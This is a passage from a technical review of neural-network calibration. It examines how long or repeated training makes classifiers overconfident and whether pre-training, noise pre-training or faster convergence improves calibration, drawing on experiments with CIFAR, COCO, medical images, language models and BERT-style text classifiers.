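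"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" shows that a classifier's calibration can worsen while its accuracy improves. The paper reports training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 250 and 375. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped sharply at epoch 250. Over the rest of the run, test cross-entropy rose again while test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. Stopping soon after epoch 250 would have given better probabilities but a higher test error.

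Guo and colleagues also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update and so limits how large the logits can become. More weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best, as one would expect if large weights were responsible. But they say they cannot claim causality. Weight decay and network size change many things besides the scale of the logits.

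Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) examined the source of the rising test loss in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 150, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. After pass 150, the test loss and the ECE both rose markedly. The whole rise in loss came from images that the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images continued to fall. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on a single class for both groups, so the network grew more confident even when it was wrong. The same happens in the table above, where a larger $c$ lowers the loss on the 90 per cent of predictions that are correct and raises it on the other 10 per cent.

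If training length is measured as the number of passes times the learning rate, the first 150 passes contribute 15 and the remaining 200 only 1.1, so about 93 per cent of the training was over before the overconfidence set in. A high learning rate probably makes the weights jump around too much for the network to fit its training labels closely until the rate drops to 0.01. This is another reason to compare pre-trained and scratch networks at the same training loss.

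To test the role of the logits, Mukhoti and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class. This factor shrinks the loss most for examples that the network already classifies confidently. With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient for an example at $p = 0.5$ is 38 per cent of its size under cross-entropy, and at $p = 0.9$ it is only 0.4 per cent. Enlarging the logits further for confident examples therefore barely reduces the loss.

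With the same network and the same 350 passes, replacing cross-entropy with focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) reduced the calibration error from 4.33 to 1.95 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 17.52 to 5.08 per cent on CIFAR-100, measured with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The best temperature, which indicates how far the logits were out of scale, was 2.5 and 2.1 with cross-entropy and 1.1 on both datasets with focal loss. The weights of the last layer also fit this account. They were smaller with cross-entropy at first, but became larger than with focal loss between passes 150 and 250, when the miscalibration appeared.

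This is better evidence for the mechanism than the training curves alone, because the number of passes was equal and only the loss changed. It also shows that long training does not always cause overconfidence. But focal loss can overcorrect. On a two-class set of film reviews, it raised the calibration error from 7.27 to 16.01 per cent, and the best temperature was 0.5, which means the logits had become too small.

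### Repeated examples and the generalisation gap

In the derivation, longer training makes a classifier overconfident when it repeats the same examples many times, but not when every batch contains only new examples. With new examples, the training loss is an estimate of the test loss, which in the table is lowest at the calibrated scale of ln 9. Growth beyond that scale would raise the loss, so training would reverse it.

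Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, made this comparison. They start from an inequality that holds for any classifier:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{training ECE} \;+\; \bigl|\,\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\,\bigr|$$

The last term is the calibration gap. They then make two claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even early in training, when the network still makes many training errors. The second is that the calibration gap is no larger than the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. If both hold, the test ECE cannot be much larger than the generalisation gap.

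Only the inequality is proved mathematically. Carrell and colleagues base the two claims on their experiments, say that neither is true universally, and leave open exactly when they hold. For example, a network that classifies all its training and test examples correctly, but always with a confidence of 0.6, is an exception, with a generalisation gap of zero and an ECE of 0.4. Cross-entropy training would normally remove such underconfidence, because scaling up the logits would lower the loss. The derivation above gives one reason to expect the first claim to hold, since the best scale for the logits is the one at which confidence matches training accuracy, at least when all scores are the same size.

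For the main experiment they used CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million images produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They kept only the cars and trucks and trained two copies of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. One copy trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, while the other received 10,000 new images each time. Both processed a million images in total, and neither was pre-trained.

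The network with repeated images went through three stages:

| Batch | Test error | Calibration on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | Still high | Good |
| 992 | Lower | Worsening, with most confidences at 0.9 or above |
| 4,032 | Near its final value | Poor, with the ECE close to the test error |

By the last stage, the network's training error and training ECE were both approaching zero. The test ECE was near the test error, which is the limit in the worked example as $c$ grows. With fresh images, the test ECE followed almost the same course until about batch 500 and then stayed low. Overconfidence therefore comes from repeating images, which lets the network fit the labels of particular images, rather than from the number of updates alone.

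Further runs used convolutional networks and other designs, as well as a ten-class version of the task with 25,000 images. Throughout training, the calibration gap stayed below the generalisation gap and was roughly proportional to it. In the two-class task, final test error and ECE were also nearly linearly related across networks trained to the end on 500 to 10,000 images. All these runs used the same family of artificial images, without data augmentation, so they give little evidence of how tight the bound is in other settings.

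Measuring ECE alone cannot show whether pre-training improves calibration by providing features that generalise better or by allowing training to stop after a few passes, because both can keep the generalisation gap small.

### Language models trained on mostly new text

Language models provide a test on a much larger scale. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout pre-training. They tested the 1.4-billion-parameter model after 256 and 512 updates, then at doubling intervals from 2,000 updates up to the final checkpoint at 143,000.

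On held-out text, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at the start. After that, accuracy kept rising while the ECE levelled off at a low value. Overconfidence did not grow over tens of thousands of additional updates, whereas it does in image classifiers trained on CIFAR.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a large and varied body of text makes it hard for a model to become overconfident about common text. The lack of repetition probably explains much of this. The standard Pythia models were trained for only about one pass over their data, so nearly every batch was new text. This is similar to training the vision transformer on fresh images, and the outcome was the same.

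This comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR-5m because nobody varied the amount of repetition while keeping the rest constant. The text was also very large relative to the model, which would have made memorisation difficult even with several passes. How a text continues is also harder to predict than whether a photograph shows a car or a truck. Common phrases appear in the training data with many different endings, so the best confidence in any one ending is below 100%, even on that data. This unpredictability may have helped limit overconfidence, but it cannot be the full explanation, because a long passage is usually unique and a large enough model could memorise how it continues.

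The results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, are harder to interpret. Calibration mostly improved during pre-training, then worsened at the final checkpoint, which Zhu and colleagues tentatively attributed to overfitting. But a single checkpoint is weak evidence for a change of trend. Accuracy also stayed near 25 per cent, barely better than guessing, so ECE mostly measured how far the average confidence was from 0.25.

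### Where calibration and accuracy part ways

If overconfidence builds up over repeated passes, an earlier checkpoint of the same network should be better calibrated than the final one. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found this in three cases: a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and the language model Llama3-8B fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In each, the ECE on held-out data reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little further.

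The language model is the most relevant of the three because it was certainly pre-trained. It lost its good calibration with further fine-tuning, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Pre-trained features alone evidently do not prevent overconfidence. They may still reduce it, but the experiment included no comparable model trained from scratch to test this.

However, stopping training earlier does not always improve calibration. Xie and colleagues compared the residual network at epochs 40, 60 and 200. The ECE was highest at epoch 40, when accuracy was lowest, and fell to its minimum at epoch 60. By epoch 200, the ECE had risen again, although accuracy was at its highest. If two networks are compared after the same number of epochs, one may therefore not yet have reached its lowest ECE while the other has already passed it.

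They also divided the CIFAR-10 images into a group the epoch-60 network was confident about and a group it was uncertain about. As ordinary training continued, confidence on the uncertain group rose until it nearly matched confidence on the confident group. Using temperature scaling to lower all the confidences afterwards can restore the difference only if the logits of the two groups still differ.

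In a further test, they made predictions from the features alone, by comparing each image's features with the average features of each class. These predictions do not use the last layer's weights, yet their ECE was also lowest at epoch 60 and rose afterwards. Growth in those weights therefore cannot be the only cause of the overconfidence. Long training also seems to draw the features of each class closer together, including those of ambiguous images. If so, the length of training affects the features themselves, and an experiment that varies one will usually vary the other.

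The early checkpoint is less accurate than the final network, sometimes considerably. Mukhoti and colleagues selected the checkpoint of their cross-entropy network that had the lowest ECE on held-out data. It was better calibrated on the test set than the final network, but its test error was significantly higher.

Berta and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error. After each pass over the data, they fitted a temperature on held-out examples. They used the remaining loss to estimate refinement error and the reduction in loss to estimate calibration error. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, calibration error was lowest early in training, while refinement error kept falling for longer. The total loss reached its minimum between these two points. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss, the usual rule, therefore gives a network that is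 already somewhat overconfident and could still have learned to separate the classes better.

One proposed method is to train until refinement error is lowest and then correct the confidence with a temperature. Over ten runs each of two architectures on three image datasets, this generally gave a lower test loss than the usual stopping rule followed by the same correction. The method works to the extent that the harm from long training lies in the scale of the logits, which a temperature can correct.

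Either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with many features, gradually weakening a penalty on the weights instead of lengthening training. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error reached its minimum first, as in their image experiments. When a few informative features were hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reached its minimum first, and loosening the penalty further still improved calibration. They suggest that genomics data may fit this second case. They also report that the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affect how calibration error develops in real networks, so the number of passes through the training data before overconfidence begins will differ between set-ups.

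### Early stopping in theory

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) also proves that, in logistic regression, stopping early determines whether the classifier's probabilities are good or bad. The paper considers a linear classifier with at least as many features as training examples. The features follow a normal distribution, and the labels are random, with probabilities given by some true set of weights $w^*$. Because the labels are noisy, no classifier can be right every time on new data, but with so many features, some set of weights fits every training label, including the noise.

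They measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true probability of a class. This is stricter than ECE, because a classifier that ignores its input can have an ECE of zero but would still have a nonzero error by their measure.

If training stops at the right time, this error approaches zero as the number of training examples grows. If it instead runs to convergence, the weights grow without limit, the test loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. The ECE also stays above zero, because confidence approaches 1 while label noise keeps accuracy below 1. The data, model and starting weights are the same in both cases, and only the stopping time differs.

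In one version of the theorem, training should stop when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights would give on the same examples. Any further reduction comes from fitting noise. Nobody knows the true weights in practice, so the theorem guarantees that a good stopping time exists but doesn't show how to find it. The condition depends on the training loss rather than the number of updates, which is consistent with what happened on CIFAR-10 when the learning rate dropped.

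Wu and colleagues also extend the link between short training and a penalty on the weights from the quadratic loss in the single-weight calculation to any smooth convex loss, provided the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough. They compare the weights after $t$ updates from zero with the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. At every stopping time, the two sets of weights point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. This correspondence is loose, and the theorem does not apply directly to deep networks because their losses are not convex.

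In the theoretical model of Wu and colleagues, early stopping also improves accuracy. For a broad class of problems, a classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially many. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both test loss and test error rose once the classifier fitted all its labels. By contrast, the deep network of Guo and colleagues became more accurate as its test loss rose. One likely reason is that a deep network keeps improving its features late in training, while a linear classifier's features are fixed.

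### Better features or smaller logits

All checkpoints in a training run come from the same starting weights, so if ECE rises between an early and a late checkpoint, the continued training must have caused it. The experiment with fresh and repeated images and the proof for logistic regression support the same conclusion under tighter control. Repeated training is enough to make a classifier overconfident if the classifier can fit its training labels but still makes mistakes on new inputs. So the difference in training length could have produced the calibration gap that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found, even if the pre-trained features contributed nothing.

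But a sufficient cause need not be the only one at work. Berta and colleagues have a simple model in which features can matter just as much. The inputs of two equally common classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread, and a linear classifier separates them. Two numbers then determine its calibration. One is its confidence level $b$, the overall size of its scores, which grows with its weights. The other is its expertise $a$, which measures how well the direction of the weights separates the classes, and which gives an error rate of

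$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when $b = a$ and overconfident when $b$ is larger.

A classifier with an error rate of 10 per cent has an expertise of 2.56, and one with an error rate of 5 per cent has an expertise of 3.29. If both have a confidence level of 3.29, the first is overconfident and the second is perfectly calibrated. Shorter training might calibrate the first classifier by keeping its confidence level at 2.56, or better features might do so by raising its expertise to 3.29. Pre-training could do either, or some of both, and the ECE would be zero in each case.

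However, the error rates would differ, because stopping training from scratch early enough for good calibration can make a network's predictions clearly worse, as Mukhoti and colleagues found.

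## Why do pre-trained networks converge faster, and can that help calibration without useful features?

Pre-trained networks converge faster, so their training can stop early without losing much accuracy. If the speed comes from the learned features, even the optimisation explanation depends on them. But if it comes from something simpler, such as the sizes of the starting weights, a network with no learned image features might be as easy to train and as well calibrated. The best-known measurements of the speed come from He and colleagues, who studied object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names its class.

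### How long training from scratch takes to catch up

They trained the detector Mask R-CNN with and without ImageNet pre-training, using five training lengths. The table gives average precision on COCO for versions built on a 50-layer and a 101-layer network. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that rewards correct classes and well-placed boxes.

| Updates | Passes over COCO | 50 layers, from scratch | 50 layers, pre-trained | 101 layers, from scratch | 101 layers, pre-trained |
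|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 24 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 37 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 49 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 61 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 73 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

After 24 passes over COCO, a typical length for fine-tuning, the 50-layer detector trained from scratch was 3.5 points behind the pre-trained one, but after 73 passes it was 0.2 points ahead. Pre-training saved roughly two thirds of the passes but did not improve the final score.

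He and colleagues did all the extra training at the high learning rate. However long the run was, they cut the rate tenfold for the last 60,000 updates and tenfold again for the last 20,000, because longer training at low rates often led to overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network of Mukhoti and colleagues began to be overconfident just after such a cut. Detectors trained from scratch may therefore catch up in accuracy without becoming much more overconfident, but He and colleagues did not measure calibration in their COCO experiments.

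With less training data, the scratch detectors kept up only to a point. For these runs, He and colleagues chose the training settings that suited the pre-trained detector and used the same ones from scratch:

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 images, the pre-trained detector needed 60,000 updates and the one trained from scratch needed 220,000, or about 96 and 352 passes through the data. With 1,000 images, a separate search for good settings raised the score for training from scratch only to 5.4. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch on 15,000 images scored 77.6, against 82.7 with pre-training, even with eight times as many updates. He and colleagues suspect that VOC behaves like a smaller dataset because it has only 2.3 labelled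 objects per image, compared with about seven in COCO.

The run with 1,000 images is the most informative for calibration. The training loss of the detector trained from scratch caught up with that of the pre-trained one, so both fitted their training data about equally well. The pre-trained detector still did far better on new images, which means pre-training did more than save time. A larger gap between training and test performance leaves more room for overconfidence, so pre-trained features could plausibly improve calibration on small datasets even at equal training loss. With 10,000 images or more, there is no sign of this effect in the detection scores.

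### The sizes of the weights

Several things could explain why pre-trained networks converge faster. The network may already compute features that the new task needs. Its weights may have sizes that suit gradient descent, or they may lie in a region of the loss landscape where gradient descent can make progress easily.

The sizes of the weights matter because a signal passes through many layers. If each layer enlarges the signal by 10 per cent, 50 layers enlarge it about 117 times, and if each shrinks it by 10 per cent, only about half a per cent is left. The gradients that travel back through the layers grow or shrink in the same way, so some layers learn far too fast and others hardly at all. Standard random initialisation sets the spread of the weights to prevent this, and normalisation layers rescale the signals during training.

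Batch normalisation, the usual way to normalise signals in a network, worked poorly for training object detectors from scratch. It rescales each signal by its mean and spread over the current batch, but only about two high-resolution photographs fit on each processor, too few to estimate those values well. Fine-tuning avoids the problem by keeping the mean and spread from pre-training. When He and colleagues switched to normalisation methods that work with small batches, the detectors trained well from scratch. Part of the apparent need for pre-training had therefore come from the problem with batch normalisation.

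In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the weights' scale on training for medical imaging. They calculated the mean and variance of the weights in each layer of a 50-layer residual network pre-trained on ImageNet, then drew each layer's new weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. This keeps the scale of every layer but destroys the features. The network converged noticeably faster than one with ordinary random weights on retinal photographs and chest x-rays.

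On the retinal photographs, they also varied the number of training images. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that the network ranks an eye in need of referral above one that is not, in per cent:

| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Pre-trained mean and variance only | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

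With 10,000 images, the mean and variance alone gave 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pre-training added. With 100,000 images, pre-training added hardly any benefit. In a similar earlier test on handwritten digits, Erhan and colleagues recovered only about a fifth of the benefit.

A better learning rate might have produced the same speed-up, since the size of the weights affects how fast a normalised layer learns. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so an update at the same learning rate is four times as large relative to the weights. With Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels out the size of the gradient, the relative change only doubles. Raghu and colleagues used Adam for the retinal images and gradient descent with momentum for the x-rays, with standard settings that they did not tune to each model. Some of the speed-up may therefore be due to a learning rate that was too low for ordinary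 random weights.

Like the AUROC in the 2019 tests, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so these figures do not measure calibration.

### Useful features and simple image statistics

Raghu and colleagues also kept the pre-trained weights in the first few layers, drew the rest at random, and counted the updates needed to reach an AUC of 91 per cent. Each additional group of pre-trained layers reduced this number, but the first layer gave the largest single gain. That layer mainly detects stripes and edges in different orientations, using patterns known as Gabor filters. When they generated such filters from a formula and put them in the first layer, the network trained as fast as with the pre-trained layer. The first layer's features therefore do speed up training, but the network doesn't need to learn them from photographs.

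Later layers matter more in other networks. According to *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), the time convolutional networks took to reach their best validation result fell roughly linearly with the number of pre-trained layers. In vision transformers, most of the gain came from the first few blocks. Pre-trained transformers combined local and global attention, while those trained only on the medical images attended mainly to the whole image at once.

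In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested how much of the speed depends on recognisable features. They took the target task's images, which were photographs, clip art and simple drawings, cut them into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. Large blocks still contain pieces of objects, but single-pixel blocks leave only the collection of colours, so features that respond to edges or wheels become useless. They then fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the shuffled images and trained the same architecture from scratch for comparison.

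As the blocks became smaller, test accuracy fell for both networks. The relative accuracy advantage of pre-training also shrank on photographs and clip art, as one would expect if it came from reusing features, but it did not shrink on the drawings.

The results were different for training speed, which Neyshabur and colleagues measured as the average training accuracy over 100 passes. This average is high if a network fits its training labels early. The pre-trained network kept roughly the same speed at all block sizes, while the network trained from scratch became drastically slower as the blocks shrank. They conclude that the gain in speed does not depend on feature reuse and attribute it to low-level statistics that survive the shuffling, such as the distribution of pixel values. But the pre-trained weights also kept their sizes in this experiment, so the scaling effect that Raghu and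 colleagues found could explain part of the result.

With the shuffled images, fast convergence probably harms calibration. The pre-trained network still fits the training labels quickly, but its accuracy on new images falls. Since cross-entropy training tends to match confidence to training accuracy, the network should become overconfident as the gap between training and test accuracy grows. Without useful features, faster convergence would then produce this overconfidence after fewer passes through the training data.

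One observation on unshuffled images favours the representation explanation. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the test images only the pre-trained network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those only the scratch network got wrong included many easy ones. A network whose mistakes are mostly on ambiguous images can be well calibrated by lowering its confidence on just those images. It is unknown whether the pre-trained networks did this, because the researchers compared the images by eye and did not examine confidence.

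### Pre-training on random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel and colleagues (2020) kept the useful images but removed the useful labels. They pre-trained a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which the network can only memorise, then fine-tuned it on different CIFAR-10 images with either real or random labels. The pre-training helped in some training settings and hurt in others.

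Maennel and colleagues explain what such a network learns in terms of the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most. In photographs, for instance, large areas tend to become lighter or darker together, while neighbouring pixels seldom change independently. The researchers prove that in convolutional and fully connected networks, the principal components of the weights come to align with those of the images, even though the labels are meaningless. The network thus learns the statistics of its inputs without learning anything about the classes.

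Pre-training on random labels is a poor candidate for improving calibration. If each image keeps the same random label throughout, the network can lower its loss by memorising the labels and enlarging its logits. Its predictions on new images are then confident but no better than guesses. Replacing the last layer before fine-tuning would remove part of that confidence, but anything the earlier layers contributed to it would remain.

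### A connected region of the loss

We can picture a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the loss as the height at that point. A basin is a broad, low region without ridges. If pre-training places the network inside a basin of the target task, gradient descent has a short, easy path to a solution.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested for ridges by mixing the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of two trained networks:

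$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Performance did not drop anywhere along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but it did drop between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. On photographs, the weights of two fine-tuned networks ended 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. The gap was much smaller on chest x-rays, where the distances were 200 and 255.

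The fine-tuned networks also computed similar features. On chest x-rays, the first group of layers in two fine-tuned networks had a similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for two networks trained from scratch. It is hard to attribute the faster convergence to the starting region alone, because a network that starts in a good region also starts with particular features, and the mixing experiment varied both together.

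This finding doesn't bear directly on calibration either, because Neyshabur and colleagues measured the ridges by test accuracy on photographs and drawings and by AUC on x-rays. Multiplying the weights and offsets of a network's last layer by a factor that grows from 1 to 5 moves the network along a straight line through weight space. Accuracy stays the same along this line, but average confidence may rise from 0.90 to nearly 1. A well-calibrated network and a badly overconfident one can therefore lie in the same basin.

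### What speed alone does to calibration

Suppose pre-training did nothing except make training $s$ times as fast. Both networks would then pass through the same stages, and after $t$ passes the ECE of the pre-trained one would be

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{pre-trained}}(t) = \text{ECE}_{\text{scratch}}(s\,t)$$

At equal training loss, the two networks would be equally well calibrated. After equal numbers of passes through the data, the faster one would be further along in training and usually more overconfident. In the two-class example with a test accuracy of 90 per cent, a scratch network with a score size of 3 has an ECE of 0.053. If scores grow with the logarithm of training time, a network that trains three times as fast has a score size of about 4.1 by then and an ECE of 0.084. The faster network is better calibrated only early in training, while ECE is still falling.

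Faster convergence alone can therefore improve calibration in the long run only if someone stops training sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues did, after 10 passes on CIFAR instead of 100. On COCO, pre-training made convergence about three times as fast. If the factor was similar on CIFAR, the fine-tuned networks stopped at a stage that a scratch network reaches after about 30 passes, or earlier still given their much lower learning rate. The speed-up on CIFAR may well have been different, but it would have had to exceed ten for the fine-tuned networks to be further along in training than the scratch networks.

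In a recent experiment outside classification, pre-training made networks lose calibration faster. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studies networks that predict properties of systems of atoms and estimate their own uncertainty. One group trained only on high-fidelity data, meaning results of accurate calculations, while the other first pre-trained on low-fidelity data. The pre-trained networks ranked their predictions by likely error better from the first epoch, and the ranking then improved further in both groups.

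Calibration worsened in both groups, and much faster after pre-training. The table gives the calibration error of aleatoric uncertainty, the part that the networks attribute to noise in the data, on two kinds of shifted test data:

| Test data | After 100 epochs of fine-tuning | After 300 epochs without pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar systems | About 80 | About 14 |
| Unfamiliar energies | About 200 | About 70 |

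The error of epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited knowledge, ended close to or below its initial value. These networks predict numbers instead of classes, so the figures cannot be compared with an ECE. Still, they show that a pre-trained start does not protect calibration in general. They also separate two benefits that are easy to confuse, because the pre-trained networks' uncertainty estimates were better at distinguishing reliable predictions from unreliable ones but worse at matching the size of the errors.

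### Pre-training on noise

Pre-training that teaches a network nothing about the data could still help calibration by changing the path of training as well as its speed. Cheon and Paik (2024) tested this kind of pre-training in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. They trained a network on images of pure random noise, 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, and gave each image a random label from ten classes. They drew new noise and new labels at every update, so the network could not memorise the examples or learn anything about real images.

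What the network can learn is to be unsure. If all ten labels are equally likely whatever the input, the expected cross-entropy of an output $p$ is

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \ln p_k$$

The expected loss is lowest when every $p_k$ is 0.1, where it equals $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. An untrained network has a higher loss because its random weights produce unequal logits. If the ten logits are typical draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is about 1.54 and gets a probability of about 0.32. Accuracy is 0.10, so the network is overconfident by about 22 percentage points before any training, and its expected loss is about 2.68. Training on noise can lower this loss to 2.30 without changing accuracy.

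Cheon and Paik observed this pattern during noise training, when the loss fell while accuracy stayed at chance and confidence dropped towards 0.10. Confidence also dropped on real images, from CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, although the network had never processed any. ECE fell accordingly, but a low ECE is not useful in itself while accuracy is still at chance.

Cheon and Paik used fully connected networks with 256 units per hidden layer and, in the main analysis, only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ten networks had first been trained on noise, and ten started from ordinary random weights. After training on the images, the noise-trained networks had a significantly lower ECE ($p < 0.001$), and their average confidence did not differ significantly from their accuracy ($p = 0.131$). With ten networks per group, the first result means that nearly every noise-trained network was better calibrated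 than nearly every ordinary one, though a p-value does not measure the size of the difference. The second result is weak evidence of perfect calibration, since ten networks may be too few to detect a small error.

The noise-trained networks also became more accurate, which by itself lowers overconfidence. Cheon and Paik compared the two groups at equal accuracy, and separately after equal numbers of epochs. The noise-trained networks had lower ECE in both comparisons. If noise had only made training faster, both groups would have been at the same stage at equal accuracy and should have had the same ECE. So the noise seems to have changed how confidence and accuracy develop together.

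Neither comparison holds everything else fixed. The noise-trained networks may have made fewer passes over the images when compared at equal accuracy, and may have been more accurate when compared after the same number of passes. A comparison at equal training loss would be more informative. Still, these comparisons control for more than those of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose groups differed in learning rate and dropout as well as in the number of passes.

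### Why a cautious start might have a lasting effect

It is not obvious why initial confidence should matter after long training. In the simple model in which a correct score $c$ grows at the rate $e^{-c}$, a network that starts at $c_0$ reaches

$$c(\tau) = \ln\bigl(e^{c_0} + \tau\bigr)$$

after an amount of training $\tau$. Starting values of 0 and 1.5 lead to scores of 0.69 and 1.70 at $\tau = 1$, but 4.62 and 4.65 at $\tau = 100$. The head start disappears.

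That calculation applies to training images, but some of the initial randomness can survive on new images. Plain gradient descent changes the weights of a linear classifier only by adding multiples of its training images. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions, and 1,000 training images cover at most 1,000 of them. In the remaining directions, the initial random weights never change. They add random amounts to the scores of new images, which raises confidence without improving accuracy. Noise images vary in all directions, so training on them can suppress the leftover randomness in all of them.

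This fits Cheon and Paik's finding that noise helped most in deep networks with little training data, though it also reduced ECE significantly with larger training sets. Their networks were not linear, and they used Adam and weight decay, so the argument is at best part of the explanation. If the argument is right, the benefit should be smaller for networks trained on all 50,000 CIFAR images, like those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

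Some of the effect might occur without noise training. Setting the last layer's weights and offsets to zero gives every class an initial probability of 0.1, whatever the input. If networks that started this way ended up as well calibrated as the noise-trained ones, low initial confidence would be enough; otherwise, noise training must have changed the earlier layers in some useful way. Cheon and Paik compare noise training only with ordinary random weights, which leaves both possibilities open.

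The distinction matters for ImageNet pre-training because fine-tuning normally replaces the last layer. This removes any caution or overconfidence the old layer had learned, and initial confidence then depends on the new layer's random weights. Results from pre-training on noise therefore apply to ordinary pre-training only where they concern the earlier layers. Training on more than a million varied photographs may reduce the randomness left over from initialization in those layers, much as training on noise does, and that benefit would not require features that suit the target classes.

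Cheon and Paik go further, calling random initialisation a key factor in miscalibration, and expect their method to work on networks of any size. *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026), a press release from KAIST, the Korean institute where they did the work, repeats the claim about initialisation in more cautious terms. It also announced that the study had appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as "Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration". The journal article was peer reviewed, but it comes from the same group and is not an independent replication.

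The claim about initialisation is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-5m experiment of Carrell and colleagues. Their vision transformers also started from random weights but were well calibrated early in training, and only the one trained on repeated images became overconfident later. In that setting, random initialisation alone did not cause lasting overconfidence. The preprint on noise covers networks with two to six layers, so it is unclear how much starting with low confidence would help a large network that fits its training labels almost perfectly.

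## What do comparisons of pre-trained and randomly initialised networks show?

A year after Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika published their image experiment, a comparison of text classifiers seemed to confirm the result. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two networks pre-trained to fill in missing words in large collections of text. Both have about 110 million weights and much the same design, but RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text and with more updates. Desai and Durrett also trained two smaller networks, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, on the same tasks for comparison.

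In the first task, SNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in SWAG it picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Network | Weights | SNLI accuracy | SNLI ECE | QQP accuracy | QQP ECE | SWAG accuracy | SWAG ECE |
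|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 382,000 | 84.6 | 1.02 | 85.9 | 3.37 | 46.8 | 5.98 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 88.3 | 1.33 | 87.8 | 3.65 | 52.1 | 7.01 |
| BERT | 110 million | 90.0 | 2.54 | 90.3 | 2.71 | 79.4 | 2.49 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 91.2 | 1.93 | 91.1 | 2.33 | 82.5 | 1.76 |

The pre-trained networks were better calibrated on QQP and SWAG but worse on SNLI, where Decomposable Attention, the smallest and least accurate network, had the lowest ECE. With ten bins and 4,923 test pairs, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 1 per cent by chance, so Decomposable Attention may have had no real calibration error on SNLI.

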